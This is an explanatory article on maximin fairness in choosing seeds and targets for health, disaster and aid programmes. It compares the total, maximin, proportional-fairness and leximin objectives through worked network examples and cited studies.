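# Maximin fairness in algorithmic targeting: what it optimises and what it costs in total welfare

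## What maximin fairness asks of a targeting decision

Maximin fairness is a criterion for allocating something scarce among groups of people. It scores each possible allocation by the outcome of its worst-off group and selects the allocation with the highest score. The more common criterion selects the allocation with the largest total benefit. An algorithm can use either criterion to choose who gets housing, a cash grant or a call from a health worker, or who hears useful news first.

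Suppose a health programme can afford to train five peer leaders, who will pass on what they learn to people they know. It serves 200 people, 50 in a tightly connected core and 150 in a looser periphery. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of a network with this shape. Any two core members had a tie with probability 0.5, and any other pair with probability 0.1. A person who had the message passed it along each tie with probability 0.05. A standard algorithm chose the five starting people to maximise the expected number who would hear the message. The average core member heard it with a probability above 0.25, and the average peripheral member with a probability of about 0.05. On average, the message therefore reached about 13 people in the core and seven or eight in the periphery, although the periphery is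 three times as large.

The algorithm placed most of the five peer leaders in the core because a peer leader there starts more conversations. With these settings, a core member has about 40 ties and a peripheral member about 20. Nothing else in the algorithm favours the core. Peer leaders also count as reached, and five people are a tenth of a group of 50. A programme that followed maximin would judge the same plan only by the worst-off group's 0.05, and would look for a different set of five who could raise it.

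### Targeting and seeding

The peer-leader programme is an example of seeding, which gives something to a few people, the seeds, and relies on them to spread it. In targeting, the planner counts only what the chosen recipients get directly, such as a cash grant for one household or a flat for one family.

The two problems have the same structure. Each has a budget, usually the number k of people the programme can serve or train, and a range of feasible choices, such as all possible sets of k people. Each choice brings some benefit to each group in the population. Only at the last step does a fairness criterion combine these group benefits into a single number to maximise.

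Each group's benefit is harder to work out for some targeting decisions than for others. A planner who knows what a grant is worth to each household can calculate it from the list of recipients. With seeding, the planner also needs to know who is connected to whom, because benefits spread beyond the people chosen as seeds. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, give a six-person example. Group A is three people who all know each other. Group B is two people who know each other and a third who knows nobody. Each seed brings one unit of benefit to itself and one to each neighbour. If each group gets one seed, and B's seed is one of the connected pair, everyone in A benefits but only two of the three people in B do. Making the isolated person a seed as well equalises the groups' benefits, but B then has twice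 as many seeds as A. Unless there are no seeds at all, no choice of seeds on this network gives the groups both equal shares of seeds and equal benefits. Most work on seeding applies maximin to the groups' benefits rather than their shares of seeds.

### How a message spreads in the model

Predicting those benefits takes a model of how word gets around. Most of the work on seeding uses the independent cascade model. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, took it over from earlier research on marketing in 2003, when they gave the problem of choosing seeds its standard form. It runs in steps:

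1. At the start the k seeds have the message and nobody else does.
2. Everyone who has just received the message makes one attempt to pass it to each neighbour who lacks it. The attempt from person v to person w succeeds with probability p(v,w), whatever has happened elsewhere.
3. Those who receive it keep it, and make their own attempts in the next step. A failed attempt is final, so v never tries w again.
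4. The process stops at the first step in which nobody new hears.

In this model, a person's chance of hearing anything falls quickly with distance from a seed. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, a seed's friend hears from the seed one time in ten, and someone who can hear only through that friend does so one time in a hundred. A second, separate route through another mutual friend nearly doubles that person's chance, to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. People who have few ties and are far from any seed therefore have very little chance of hearing anything.

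Kempe and colleagues also described the process in an equivalent way that is easier to compute with. A coin toss for each possible attempt, made in advance, determines whether that attempt would succeed, and only the ties where it would succeed are kept. A person gets the message exactly when a chain of the remaining ties leads to them from a seed. Exact probabilities are impractical to compute on all but small networks, so planners estimate them by drawing many of these thinned-out networks at random and counting how often each person is connected to a seed.

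The passing probability is usually an assumption. Becker and colleagues set it at 0.05. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (Tsang, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.1 and reports that other values made little difference. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) follows another common convention, setting the probability at one divided by the number of ties leading to the person being reached, so someone with many contacts is less likely to hear from any particular one. A figure such as the 0.05 for the periphery describes a modelled network, and a planner should read it more as a comparison between groups than as a forecast.

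### The two objectives

Groups differ in size, so comparing head counts would be misleading. The group outcome rate u_c(S) is the expected benefit to group c when the programme chooses the set of people S, divided by n_c, the number of people in the group. If the benefit is hearing a message, this rate is the expected share of the group that hears it. In the core-periphery simulation, the two rates are 0.25 and 0.05.

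The total objective is to make the sum of benefits over all people as large as possible. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, that sum is each group's rate multiplied by its size:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_{c} n_c\,u_c(S)$$

The maximin objective is to make the lowest group outcome rate as high as possible:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \min_{c}\ u_c(S)$$

Group size affects the total objective directly, but it affects the maximin objective only through the calculation of each group's coverage rate. This difference matters most for small groups. In a population of 200, fully covering a group of four that had no coverage adds four people to the total, so a planner who maximises the total will leave that group uncovered if doing so reaches five more people elsewhere. Under maximin, the whole plan scores zero as long as that group has no coverage.

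The periphery, though, lost out because a seed placed there reached fewer people, not because of its size. One percentage point equals 1.5 people in the periphery and half a person in the core, so the total objective if anything gives the periphery's rate more weight. A group can therefore do badly under the total objective either because it is too small to add much to the sum or because it is too poorly connected for a seed to spread far within it.

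The maximin objective doesn't measure how much the other groups lose. For example, a new plan for the 200 people might raise the periphery from 0.05 to 0.06 and lower the core from 0.25 to 0.10. The periphery would gain 1.5 people and the core would lose 7.5, but the new plan would still rank higher under maximin. The price of fairness is the total benefit that a programme loses by adopting a fairness objective. Some versions of the criterion limit this loss where they can without hurting the worst-off group. Tsang and colleagues, for instance, look for the seed set with the highest total among those that achieve the best possible minimum.

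### Where the criterion comes from

Maximin fairness has its philosophical roots in the difference principle of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Rawls applied it to the economic system of a whole society, giving priority to the lowest income class, and only alongside equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. His case for the principle doesn't automatically carry over to a decision as small as a programme's choice of five peer leaders.

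Engineers came to a similar rule while dealing with congestion, which occurs when a communication network can't carry all the traffic its users offer. *Data Networks*, a textbook by Bertsekas and Gallager whose account of the subject draws on work from 1981, shows that total throughput can be a poor guide to whose traffic to hold back. Suppose a network has ten links in a row, and each can carry one unit per second. Ten users each need a different link, and an eleventh needs all ten. Shutting off the eleventh user gives the highest total, ten units per second. Giving every user the same rate, half a unit per second, reduces the total to 5.5.

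Bertsekas and Gallager's rule, max-min flow control, raises the lowest rate as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Maximin with ties resolved in this order is also called leximin. The resulting rates can be unequal. In another of their examples, three users share a crowded link and get a third of a unit each. One of the three also crosses a second link, where the only other user can have two thirds. Cutting that user back to one third would waste capacity and help nobody. Similarly, in a health programme, a high rate in one group violates maximin only when it keeps the lowest rate down.

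Two papers introduced the criterion to seeding in 2019. In *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019) considered news that travels by word of mouth, such as job openings, and the people at the edge of a network who miss it. They proposed maximising the lowest probability, over all individuals, of receiving the information, and noted that this bears some resemblance to Rawls's principle. In a plain-language summary published by Microsoft, *Minimizing gaps in information access on social networks while maximizing the spread*, Fish explains that the seeds that raise the average most are often the people with the most acquaintances, which leaves people with few connections a small chance of hearing. Fish and colleagues prove that maximising average access can widen the gap between two groups while the group that started behind gains nothing. Maximin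 rules out that case, but they construct a small network in which the gap still grows under maximin.

Tsang and colleagues applied the criterion to groups instead of individuals, such as those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, and allowed a person to belong to several. They linked it to the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a policy treats a group unfairly if that group's success rate is substantially worse than that of other groups. The individual version is the special case in which every person is a group of one. Six years later, Rui and colleagues described the group version as widely adopted, which they attributed to its simplicity and intuitive appeal.

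### Where the choice arises

Tsang and colleagues were thinking of a programme to prevent HIV among young people experiencing homelessness. Outreach workers can't speak to everyone, so they train some of the young people to talk to their friends about condoms and testing. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (2020) reports a field test of this approach with 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large US city. In one arm, an algorithm chose the peer leaders. In another, the programme recruited the young people with the most ties, the standard method in public health. The third arm was only observed. Key risk behaviours fell by a statistically significant amount only in the algorithm's arm. This is good evidence that the choice of peer leaders matters outside simulations. But the result is an average over everyone in the arm, which can improve even if the message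 never reaches some group within it.

Disaster preparedness raises the same question. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) uses the example of Sitka, a town of more than 8,000 people in Alaska where landslides are frequent. The town can't teach every resident how to prepare for a landslide and what to do during one, so it has to choose whom to teach. Its residents differ in age and politics, and some live there only for a season. The seasonal residents probably have fewer local ties, which would make them the easiest to miss. Distributing cash aid is also a targeting decision. It doesn't depend on a network, but a group can still lose out if it has few members or if the programme expects a grant to help them less.

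The harm in all these cases is that a system built to help as many people as possible can pass over the same group every time it runs. Tsang and colleagues looked for this in four real networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people each. Each network had 15 seeds, the people who receive the message directly, who made up roughly a quarter of its members. They ran the standard total-maximising algorithm 30 times on each network. When they divided the young people by sexual orientation, the outcome rate for the worst-off group was close to zero. The algorithm gave a minority group one seed in a single run and none in the others.

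Maximising the total doesn't always leave the worst-off group with less. Tsang and colleagues also used 20 synthetic networks of 500 people, built to model an obesity-prevention programme in California's Antelope Valley. Women and men mixed freely in these networks, and the total-maximising algorithm did slightly better for the worse-off gender than the algorithm designed for maximin. But when they grouped the same people by region and ethnicity, there was one group the total-maximising algorithm never reached in any run.

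## Defining the groups and the outcome to be compared

An algorithm can look fair under one grouping of people and unfair under another grouping of the same people, as happened in the Antelope Valley networks from Tsang and colleagues. Identifying who is worst off requires deciding whether to compare rates or headcounts, whether to count what people had before the programme, whether to compare groups or individuals, and which groups to use. Each decision can change who counts as worst off, and therefore who gets the seeds.

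### Rates or headcounts

Suppose a programme serves group A, which has 80 people, and group B, which has 40. If it informs 20 people in each group, the headcounts are equal, but a person in A is half as likely to be informed as a person in B (25% versus 50%). To inform 40 people at equal rates, the programme would have to inform about 27 in A and 13 in B.

Maximin also works badly with headcounts because the lowest headcount can never be higher than the size of the smallest group. If a third group has four members, a plan that gets the message to only four people in each group scores the same as one that also reaches everyone else in A. Dividing by group size, as Tsang and colleagues do, solves both problems.

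Comparing rates gives a person in a small group more weight than a person in a large one. One more informed person raises the rate of a four-person group by 25 percentage points and group A's rate by 1.25. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, use inequality measures from economics that weight each group by its size, so that every individual has the same weight. They accept that extra weight for small groups could be reasonable in some contexts. Maximin gives all the weight to the group with the lowest rate, whatever its size.

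### Final levels or gains

Suppose now that 40% of A (32 people) and 5% of B (two people) already know the message. The programme has 12 seeds. A is better connected, so each seed there informs four new people, while each seed in B informs one.

A planner who maximises the total puts all 12 seeds in A and informs 48 more people. A planner who applies maximin to final levels puts all 12 in B and informs only 12 more people. That brings B to 14 people out of 40, or 35%, which is still below where A started, so the planner never has a reason to give A a seed. A planner who applies maximin to the gains from the programme puts four seeds in A and eight in B, which informs another 20% of each group.

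| Objective | Seeds in A | Seeds in B | A's final level | B's final level | Newly informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 48 |
| Maximin over gains | 4 | 8 | 60% | 25% | 24 |
| Maximin over levels | 0 | 12 | 40% | 35% | 12 |

The gap between the groups starts at 35 percentage points. It stays at 35 under maximin over gains, where the price of fairness is 50%, and falls to five under maximin over levels, where the price of fairness is 75%. These percentages depend on the baseline. Maximin over levels informs 36 fewer people than the best plan. That shortfall is 75% of the 48 people the best plan would newly inform, but 44% of the 82 who would know by the end.

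Whether to compare levels or gains depends on the programme's purpose. Levels are the natural measure if it is meant to close an existing gap, and gains are if it only has to share out its own benefits fairly. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) observes that research on fair allocation overwhelmingly ignores where people start. Many real programmes take starting points into account. ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers, can make only a limited number of calls each week. It wants different demographic groups to be equally engaged after the calls, rather than to receive proportional shares of them. In Scotland, the Fairer Scotland Duty requires certain public bodies to consider how their decisions could reduce inequalities of outcome.

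Boehmer and Kreisel propose a simple procedure for such cases. People take turns picking an item, but at first only those with the lowest starting point take part. Others join once everyone already picking has caught up with them. If A and B used this procedure for the 12 seeds, B would take them all and A would never join. The procedure requires knowing and comparing everyone's starting points, which is hard for a programme that has never surveyed the people it serves.

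Most seeding models do not distinguish between levels and gains. In the standard cascade model, nobody has the message at the start, so the two are equal. A planner who uses such a model for a real campaign, where some people have already heard the message, has in effect chosen to compare gains.

A group's outcome can also be judged against what it could have gained. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares two measures for programmes that offer several services. Improvement is how much better a household does than it would with the service that helps it least. Regret is how much worse it does than it would with the service that helps it most. Suppose the best service would raise families' chance of leaving homelessness by 40 percentage points over the worst, and single adults' by 20. An allocation that raises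 families' chance by 25 points over the worst service and single adults' by 15 favours families on improvement. It favours single adults on regret, because they fall five points short of their best outcome and families fall 15 short.

Mashiat and colleagues prove that the groups can be equal on both measures only if their average possible gains are the same. They also found the conflict in the records of a regional homelessness system, which assigned households to transitional housing, rapid rehousing or emergency shelter. The two measures gave different results on whether these assignments favoured households with children or those without. A charity giving cash to poor households in Kenya faces a similar choice between the poorest households and those a grant would help most.

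### Groups or individuals

Fish and colleagues do without groups. If p_v(S) is the probability that person v gets the message from seed set S, their objective is to raise the lowest such probability in the whole network:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \min_{v}\ p_v(S)$$

Their main argument for it concerns a planner who adds seeds to a network where some people already have the message. If the network is divided into two parts, one of which is ahead, could the best choice of new seeds help only that part, even though other seeds would have helped the part that is behind?

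A planner that maximises only the total number of people informed could leave one group with nobody informed. Suppose 80 people with no ties to each other are divided into two halves of 40, and 20 people in one half already know the information. The planner has 20 more seeds. Each seed informs exactly one more person in either half, so the total is the same however the planner divides them. The planner could therefore put all 20 in the half that is already ahead and still have an optimal plan, with 40 people informed in that half and nobody in the other.

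Maximin rules this out whenever new seeds could raise the lowest probability in the worse-off part. That part contains the person with the lowest probability in the whole network, so seeds that raise the lowest probability there also raise it for the whole network. The maximin plan must do at least as well as those seeds, so it can't leave the worse-off part unchanged.

The guarantee compares the two parts by their worst-placed members, so it doesn't show that the average in the worse-off part rises by much. It also doesn't apply to the 80 people with no ties. Whatever the planner does, half of them stay uninformed, so the lowest probability is always zero and individual-level maximin can't distinguish between plans any better than the total objective can. If maximin were applied to the two halves as groups, the planner would put all 20 new seeds in the half that is behind, which would inform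 50% of each half.

The gap can grow even where the guarantee holds. In an example from Fish and colleagues, a message travels from a first person, who already has it, to a second, and from the second to two others. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the second person hears with probability 0.1 and the last two each hear with probability 0.01. The best single addition under maximin is to make the second person a seed, which raises the probability for each of the last two to 0.1. But it also raises the lowest probability among the first two people from 0.1 to 1, so the gap between the pairs grows from 0.09 to 0.9.

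Individual-level maximin is also very demanding. Someone with no ties has no chance of hearing unless they are a seed, and the minimum stays at zero until every disconnected piece of the network has a seed. Fish and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on the largest connected piece of each network. On an email network of 1,133 people, their maximin method weakened the link between a person's centrality and their chance of hearing, compared with a method that maximises reach. The objective is hard to optimise even approximately, and *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (Windham, Wendt and colleagues, 2024) reports that only heuristics are known. Maximin also treats everyone in the network as someone who ought to hear, but Fish and colleagues point out that a job advertisement should go only to people eligible for the job.

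Comparing groups avoids most of these difficulties, but a group's average can hide inequality among its members. Suppose everyone in one group hears with probability 0.5, while in another group half the members hear with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, so maximin treats them alike. The inequality measures that Liu and colleagues use divide total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. Here, the part between groups is zero and all the inequality is within the second group. However, in Liu and colleagues' test on a music-recommendation service, equalising across all users reduced total benefit much more than equalising across users grouped by country.

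The rate is also an average over many possible runs of the process. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, consider two groups that each have an expected rate of 50%. In one case, a message reaches either everyone in both groups or nobody. In another, a separate coin toss for each group decides whether the message reaches all of its members or none, so half the time it reaches only one group. The maximin score is 0.5 in both cases. They propose measuring the difference between the two groups' rates in each run, averaging it over runs and subtracting the result from one. The first case then scores 1 and the second 0.5. For a message sent only once, such as a landslide warning, the second case is a serious worry that expected rates don't reveal.

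### Which groups, and whether they overlap

The attribute that defines the groups affects both who is worst off and how much maximin reduces total welfare. Tsang and colleagues grouped people in the Antelope Valley networks by region, ethnicity, age and gender in turn. The price of fairness was more than 28% for region and below 17% for each of the other attributes.

Most people belong to several groups at once. This overlap sometimes lowers the price of fairness, because reaching a person who belongs to two groups helps both. But Tsang and colleagues prove that adding a single person to a second group can also raise the price of fairness from zero to arbitrarily close to 100%.

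Their clearest proof is about diversity constraints, which require that each group do at least as well as it could alone with its proportional quota of seeds. In the example, a popular person has 1,000 contacts, who know nobody else, and a separate pair, Xavier and Yasmin, know only each other. There is one seed, and each attempt to pass on the message succeeds with probability 0.1. Group 1 is the 1,000 contacts and Xavier. Group 2 is the popular person and Yasmin. No two members of the same group know each other, so either group alone could inform only one person with one seed. Making the popular person the seed satisfies the constraints for both groups and reaches 101 people on average.

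If Xavier also belongs to group 2, that group alone could expect to inform 1.1 people with one seed, by starting with Xavier or Yasmin. Seeding the popular person informs only one member of group 2, which breaks the constraint. Xavier has to be the seed instead, and the expected reach falls from 101 to 1.1.

The same thing can happen under maximin. Suppose group 1 has 198 people and group 2 has 99. All of group 2 and one member of group 1 form a connected cluster of 100. Two other members of group 1 know only each other, and the remaining 195 know nobody. There is one seed, and every attempt succeeds. Maximin places the seed in the cluster, because a seed anywhere else would reach nobody in group 2. The seed reaches 100 people, including one of the 198 in group 1.

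If one member of the isolated pair also counts as part of group 2, a seed in the pair reaches two of the 198 people in group 1 and one of the 100 in group 2. The lowest rate is then 1%, compared with about 0.5% if the seed goes to the cluster. The maximin plan is now to seed the pair, which reaches two people instead of 100. The network hasn't changed, and the only benefit to group 1 is that two of its members hear instead of one. The loss approaches 100% as the cluster and group 1 grow together.

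These networks are contrived, and the losses in real ones are much smaller. When Tsang and colleagues grouped homeless young people by race and birth sex together, maximin reduced the total by about 12%. Still, a planner who adds a category to a form should rerun the algorithm before assuming the change is harmless.

### Equal access and equal outcomes

Instead of comparing outcomes, as above, a planner might compare who gets the seeds, since being trained as a peer leader or getting early access to a service is itself a benefit. The six-person example from Du and colleagues showed that equal shares of seeds can leave unequal outcomes. The same problem arises when aid goes directly to people, with no network involved. As *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) explains, policymakers control who gets help, but not how people would do without it or how much it helps them.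 If one group is ahead on both counts, equal allocation can't produce equal outcomes.

Du and colleagues work out how much of an outcome gap comes from each source. In their model, a person's score rises by β if that person is a seed and by γ for each neighbour who is one. The network has two groups, A and B, of m people each. Two members of A have a tie with probability p_A, two members of B with probability p_B, and a member of A and a member of B with probability q. Write π for the share of a group's members who are seeds. If the planner chooses seeds without looking at individual ties, the expected gap (A's average score minus B's) is

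$$\text{expected gap}=a\,(\pi_A-\pi_B)+s\,\pi_B$$

$$a=\beta+\gamma\,[(m-1)p_A-mq],\qquad s=\gamma\,(m-1)(p_A-p_B)$$

The first term, the allocation part, is zero when both groups have the same share of seeds. The second, the structural part, remains as long as one group is more tightly connected than the other.

In one simulation by Du and colleagues, each group had 500 people, with p_A at 0.06, p_B at 0.02 and q at 0.005. One person in ten was a seed, and each seed added 1 to its own score and 0.3 to each neighbour's. A typical member of A had about 32 ties and a typical member of B about 12. With equal shares of seeds, the member of A had about two more seeds as neighbours, which added about 0.6 to that member's score. To close that gap, the planner would have to place about 74 of the 100 seeds in B. When they let the two groups' seed rates differ by five percentage points, about half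 the difference that would require, the gap fell from 0.586 to 0.291.

A planner who can see individual ties can achieve a smaller gap by choosing which people to seed within each group. Du and colleagues reduced the gap in these networks to 0.13 this way, while keeping the shares of seeds equal.

The result also depends on how the outcome is defined. If a person's score rises with the share of their neighbours who are seeds, rather than the number, having more neighbours is no longer an advantage. The structural part then comes only from people with no ties, and in the simulations the gap almost disappeared. A planner therefore needs to know whether people benefit from each additional friend who has the message or from the share of their friends who have it.

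The largest test used Pokec, a Slovak social network, with about 1.6 million users, 22 million ties and two groups defined by recorded gender. One user in a hundred was a seed. Giving both genders the same share of seeds and choosing the best-connected users in each left a gap of 0.1 points between their average scores. Du and colleagues' method kept the shares equal but chose different people, which reduced the gap to 0.00000024 and kept 99.14% of the total benefit. Choosing seeds at random within each gender also reduced the gap, to 0.006, but kept only 12% of the total.

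Maximin also nearly equalised outcomes and kept 99% of the total, but the test allowed access to differ by up to one percentage point. Only 1% of all users were seeds, so the actual gap of 0.74 percentage points in seed rates made members of one gender about twice as likely to be seeds as members of the other. On this network, a planner who cares about both access and outcomes could have nearly equalised both with almost no loss in the total.

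These scores come from a model in which the planner supplies the values of 1 and 0.3 and benefits stop at direct neighbours. Du and colleagues used the cascade model, which lets messages travel further, and ranked seeds by their number of ties. Keeping access nearly equal left a clearly larger outcome gap in three of the four networks they tested when the probability of passing a message on was 0.05, but in none of them when it was 0.01.

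### How a badly chosen grouping shows itself

Programmes often lack records of race, religion or sexual orientation, and may have good reasons not to collect them. They can instead use an algorithm to find clusters in the network and treat each cluster as a group. Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US presidential election, connected by hyperlinks. The groups that mattered were liberal and conservative blogs, but the algorithm also picked out some small, disconnected clusters that corresponded to neither.

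The message was unlikely to reach every one of those clusters, and as long as it missed one, the lowest rate stayed at zero. Raising the other groups' rates then did not change the score, so maximin was almost no help in choosing where to put the seeds. The resulting plan left very high inequality between liberal and conservative blogs.

If the lowest rate stays at or near zero whichever seeds the algorithm tries, or if very different seed sets get the same score, the cause may be one tiny or unreachable group. Such a group's measured rate is also the most prone to sampling error. A planner can test whether the group is determining the result by merging it with a similar group, or by giving it a seed directly and running maximin on the remaining groups.

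A grouping can also fail without any such sign. Clusters in a network reflect a social division only if people's ties follow it. On the music service Last.fm, users mostly connected with others from their own country, and the clustering algorithm recovered the countries very well. On Deezer, another music service, ties were sparse and had almost nothing to do with gender. Balancing recommendations across the Deezer clusters did no more for equality between men and women than equalising across individuals without using groups, and both did far worse than using recorded gender.

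## How maximin differs from total welfare and proportional fairness

Take the 12 seeds and two groups from the earlier example again, but suppose that nobody knows the message at the start. Each seed in A (80 people) now informs four people, counting the seed, and each seed in B (40 people) informs only itself. No message crosses between the groups. If the planner puts x seeds in A and the other 12 − x in B, the group outcome rates are

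$$u_A=\frac{4x}{80}=\frac{x}{20},\qquad u_B=\frac{12-x}{40}$$

So a seed raises A's rate by 5 percentage points or B's by 2.5. The total objective, maximin and two versions of proportional fairness all give different answers:

| Objective | Seeds in A | Seeds in B | A's rate | B's rate | People informed | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 48 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness, weighted by group size | 8 | 4 | 40% | 10% | 36 | 25% |
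| Proportional fairness, equal group weights | 6 | 6 | 30% | 15% | 30 | 37.5% |
| Maximin | 4 | 8 | 20% | 20% | 24 | 50% |

### The working

The total objective is 80u_A + 40u_B, which here equals 4x + (12 − x), or 12 + 3x. Each seed moved from B to A adds three people to the total, so maximising it puts all 12 seeds in A.

Maximin maximises the smaller of u_A and u_B. As x rises, A's rate goes up and B's goes down, so the smaller rate is highest when the two are equal. Setting x/20 equal to (12 − x)/40 gives x = 4, where both rates are 20%. Moving a seed from B to A would lower B's rate to 17.5%, and moving one from A to B would lower A's to 15%.

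Proportional fairness maximises a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_c w_c\log u_c(S)$$

Taking logarithms makes equal percentage gains count equally. Raising a group from 10% to 20% adds as much as raising a group of the same weight from 40% to 80%. With weights equal to the group sizes, the sum is 80 log(x/20) + 40 log((12 − x)/40). It peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{80}{x}=\frac{40}{12-x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=8$$

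With equal weights the condition is 1/x = 1/(12 − x), so x = 6.

Size weights count every person equally, while equal weights make a person in B count twice as much as a person in A because each group gets the same weight. *Fair Influence Maximization* uses size weights. The choice makes a difference of six people here, so a planner who reads that a method is proportionally fair should check which weights it uses.

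The objectives also differ in the weight they give to one more informed person in each group. Under the total objective, that person adds one in either group. Under proportional fairness with size weights, they add 1/u_c, which at the solution is 2.5 in A and 10 in B, so a person in B counts four times as much as a person in A. Since a seed informs four times as many people in A, the planner has no reason to move any seeds. Under maximin, one more person in the worst-off group outweighs any number of people elsewhere. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) places the three objectives on one scale of increasing aversion to inequality.

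The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so proportional fairness rules out any plan that leaves a group with nothing if another plan gives every group something. If no plan can benefit one of the groups, every plan scores minus infinity and the objective can't rank them. The planner then has to leave that group out of the sum.

### Kelly's definition

Proportional fairness comes from Frank Kelly's work in the late 1990s on sharing the capacity of communication networks. His definition doesn't mention logarithms. A plan is proportionally fair if no feasible change gives a positive sum of percentage gains, counting losses as negative. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) states the version without weights, and Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control* the weighted one. In the notation used here, plan S passes if every feasible alternative T satisfies

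$$\sum_c w_c\,\frac{u_c(T)-u_c(S)}{u_c(S)}\ \le\ 0$$

With size weights, the split of eight seeds in A and four in B passes the proportional fairness test. Moving one seed from B to A raises A's rate by 12.5% and lowers B's by 25%, so the weighted sum is 80 × 0.125 − 40 × 0.25 = 0. Any other split of the 12 seeds also gives zero, and leaving a seed unused gives a negative sum.

The maximin plan, with four seeds in A and eight in B, fails the proportional fairness test. Switching to eight seeds in A and four in B would double A's rate and halve B's, so the weighted sum of proportional changes would be 80 × 1 − 40 × 0.5 = 60, which is above zero. If the groups had equal weights, only six seeds in each would pass, because moving one seed from that split would raise one group's rate by a sixth and lower the other's by a sixth, and the changes would cancel.

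A plan that passes Kelly's test always has the highest weighted sum of logarithms, but when seeds are indivisible, a plan with the highest sum can fail the test. With 11 seeds and size weights, the sum is highest with seven seeds in A and four in B. Moving a seed from B to A gives 80/7 − 40/4, or about 1.4, which is positive, so this plan fails. Putting eight in A and three in B also fails. Only a lottery passes, in which the planner uses the seven-four split with probability two thirds and the eight-three split otherwise. A's expected number of seeds is then 7⅓, two thirds of the total.

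In Kelly's setting, proportional fairness gives a smaller share, but still something, to a user who needs more of the network's capacity. In Bertsekas and Gallager's ten-link network, maximin gives the eleventh user, who needs every link, the same half a unit as everyone else, for a total of 5.5. Proportional fairness gives that user only 1/11 of a unit, because each unit of their traffic takes up ten links, and gives the others 10/11 each, for a total of about 9.2.

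*Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (Massoulié, 2007) sets out two justifications for the rule. Kelly's own is an argument about total welfare. If only the users know how much they value capacity, they can choose their own weights, and the network can use those weights to share capacity by proportional fairness. With suitably chosen weights, this maximises total utility. A health programme that sets the weights from a population register can't rely on this argument.

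The other justification comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Massoulié reports that, if each user's benefit is proportional to the rate they receive, unweighted proportional fairness is the only rule that meets four conditions Nash proposed. The rule must waste nothing and treat users in identical positions alike. Its choice must also stay the same when options it did not choose are removed, or when any one user's benefit is measured in different units.

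Proportional fairness satisfies the condition about units, but maximin doesn't. Suppose each seed in B informed two people instead of one. This would double u_B for every split, which adds a constant to its logarithm, so both versions of proportional fairness would leave the seeds where they were. Maximin would move two seeds from B to A, leaving each group with six seeds and a rate of 30%. Proportional fairness can therefore be used when the groups' outcomes aren't measured on a common scale, but maximin can't, because it depends on which group is worst off.

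### Proportional fairness and the proportional quota

Group A has two thirds of the people, so its proportional quota is eight of the 12 seeds. Proportional fairness with size weights gives it the same number because each group's rate is a constant multiplied by its number of seeds. The constant drops out when the planner compares percentage changes, so only the group sizes determine the split.

The quota and proportional fairness can lead to different allocations when returns diminish. Suppose only 24 people in A can be reached, so the first six seeds there inform four people each and any more inform nobody new. The quota still puts eight seeds in A and four in B, which informs 28 people. Proportional fairness moves the two useless seeds to B, which informs 30 people and raises B's rate from 10% to 15% without lowering A's.

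Proportional fairness gives a different split from the quota when an extra 10% of seeds brings a larger percentage gain in one group than in the other. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough to cause this difference. If doubling the seeds multiplied the outcome by 1.5 in both groups, whatever the starting number, proportional fairness would still follow the quota.

Proportional fairness and the quota can also give different results when seeds in one group inform people in another. Suppose each seed in A informs one person in B as well as four in A. Then 12 people in B are informed however the planner splits the 12 seeds. Proportional fairness puts all the seeds in A, which informs 48 people there. The quota keeps four seeds in B, which informs 16 fewer people in A and no more in B.

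Du and colleagues found a milder version of this in their simulated networks of two equal-sized groups. The quota gave each group 50 of the 100 seeds, while maximising the sum of logarithms gave the better-connected group about 57. The other group was getting some of its benefit from that group's seeds, so losing a few of its own reduced its benefit by a smaller percentage. Proportional fairness therefore left a wider outcome gap than the quota did, and replacing a quota with it to help the worse-off group may leave that group with less.

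### Leximin and the need for a tie-break

Now suppose that only four people in B can be reached. B's rate can't go above 10%, so the lowest rate can't either. To raise the lowest rate to 10%, the planner needs four seeds in B and at least two in A. The other six seeds can go anywhere.

Plain maximin does not determine where those six go, because every split between A and B scores 10%. Sending all six to B informs nobody else and leaves the total at 12 people, while sending them all to A informs 24 more and brings the total to 36.

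When plans tie for the best minimum, there are two common ways to choose between them. One is to choose the plan with the highest total, as Tsang and colleagues do. The other is leximin. To compare two plans under leximin, the planner lists each plan's group rates from lowest to highest and chooses the plan with the higher rate at the first position where the lists differ.

With two groups, both tie-breaks put eight seeds in A and four in B, but with three groups they can select different plans. Suppose one plan gives three equally large groups rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and another gives 20%, 20% and 90%. Tsang and colleagues' rule selects the second plan because its total is higher. Leximin selects the first because its second-lowest rate is 40% rather than 20%.

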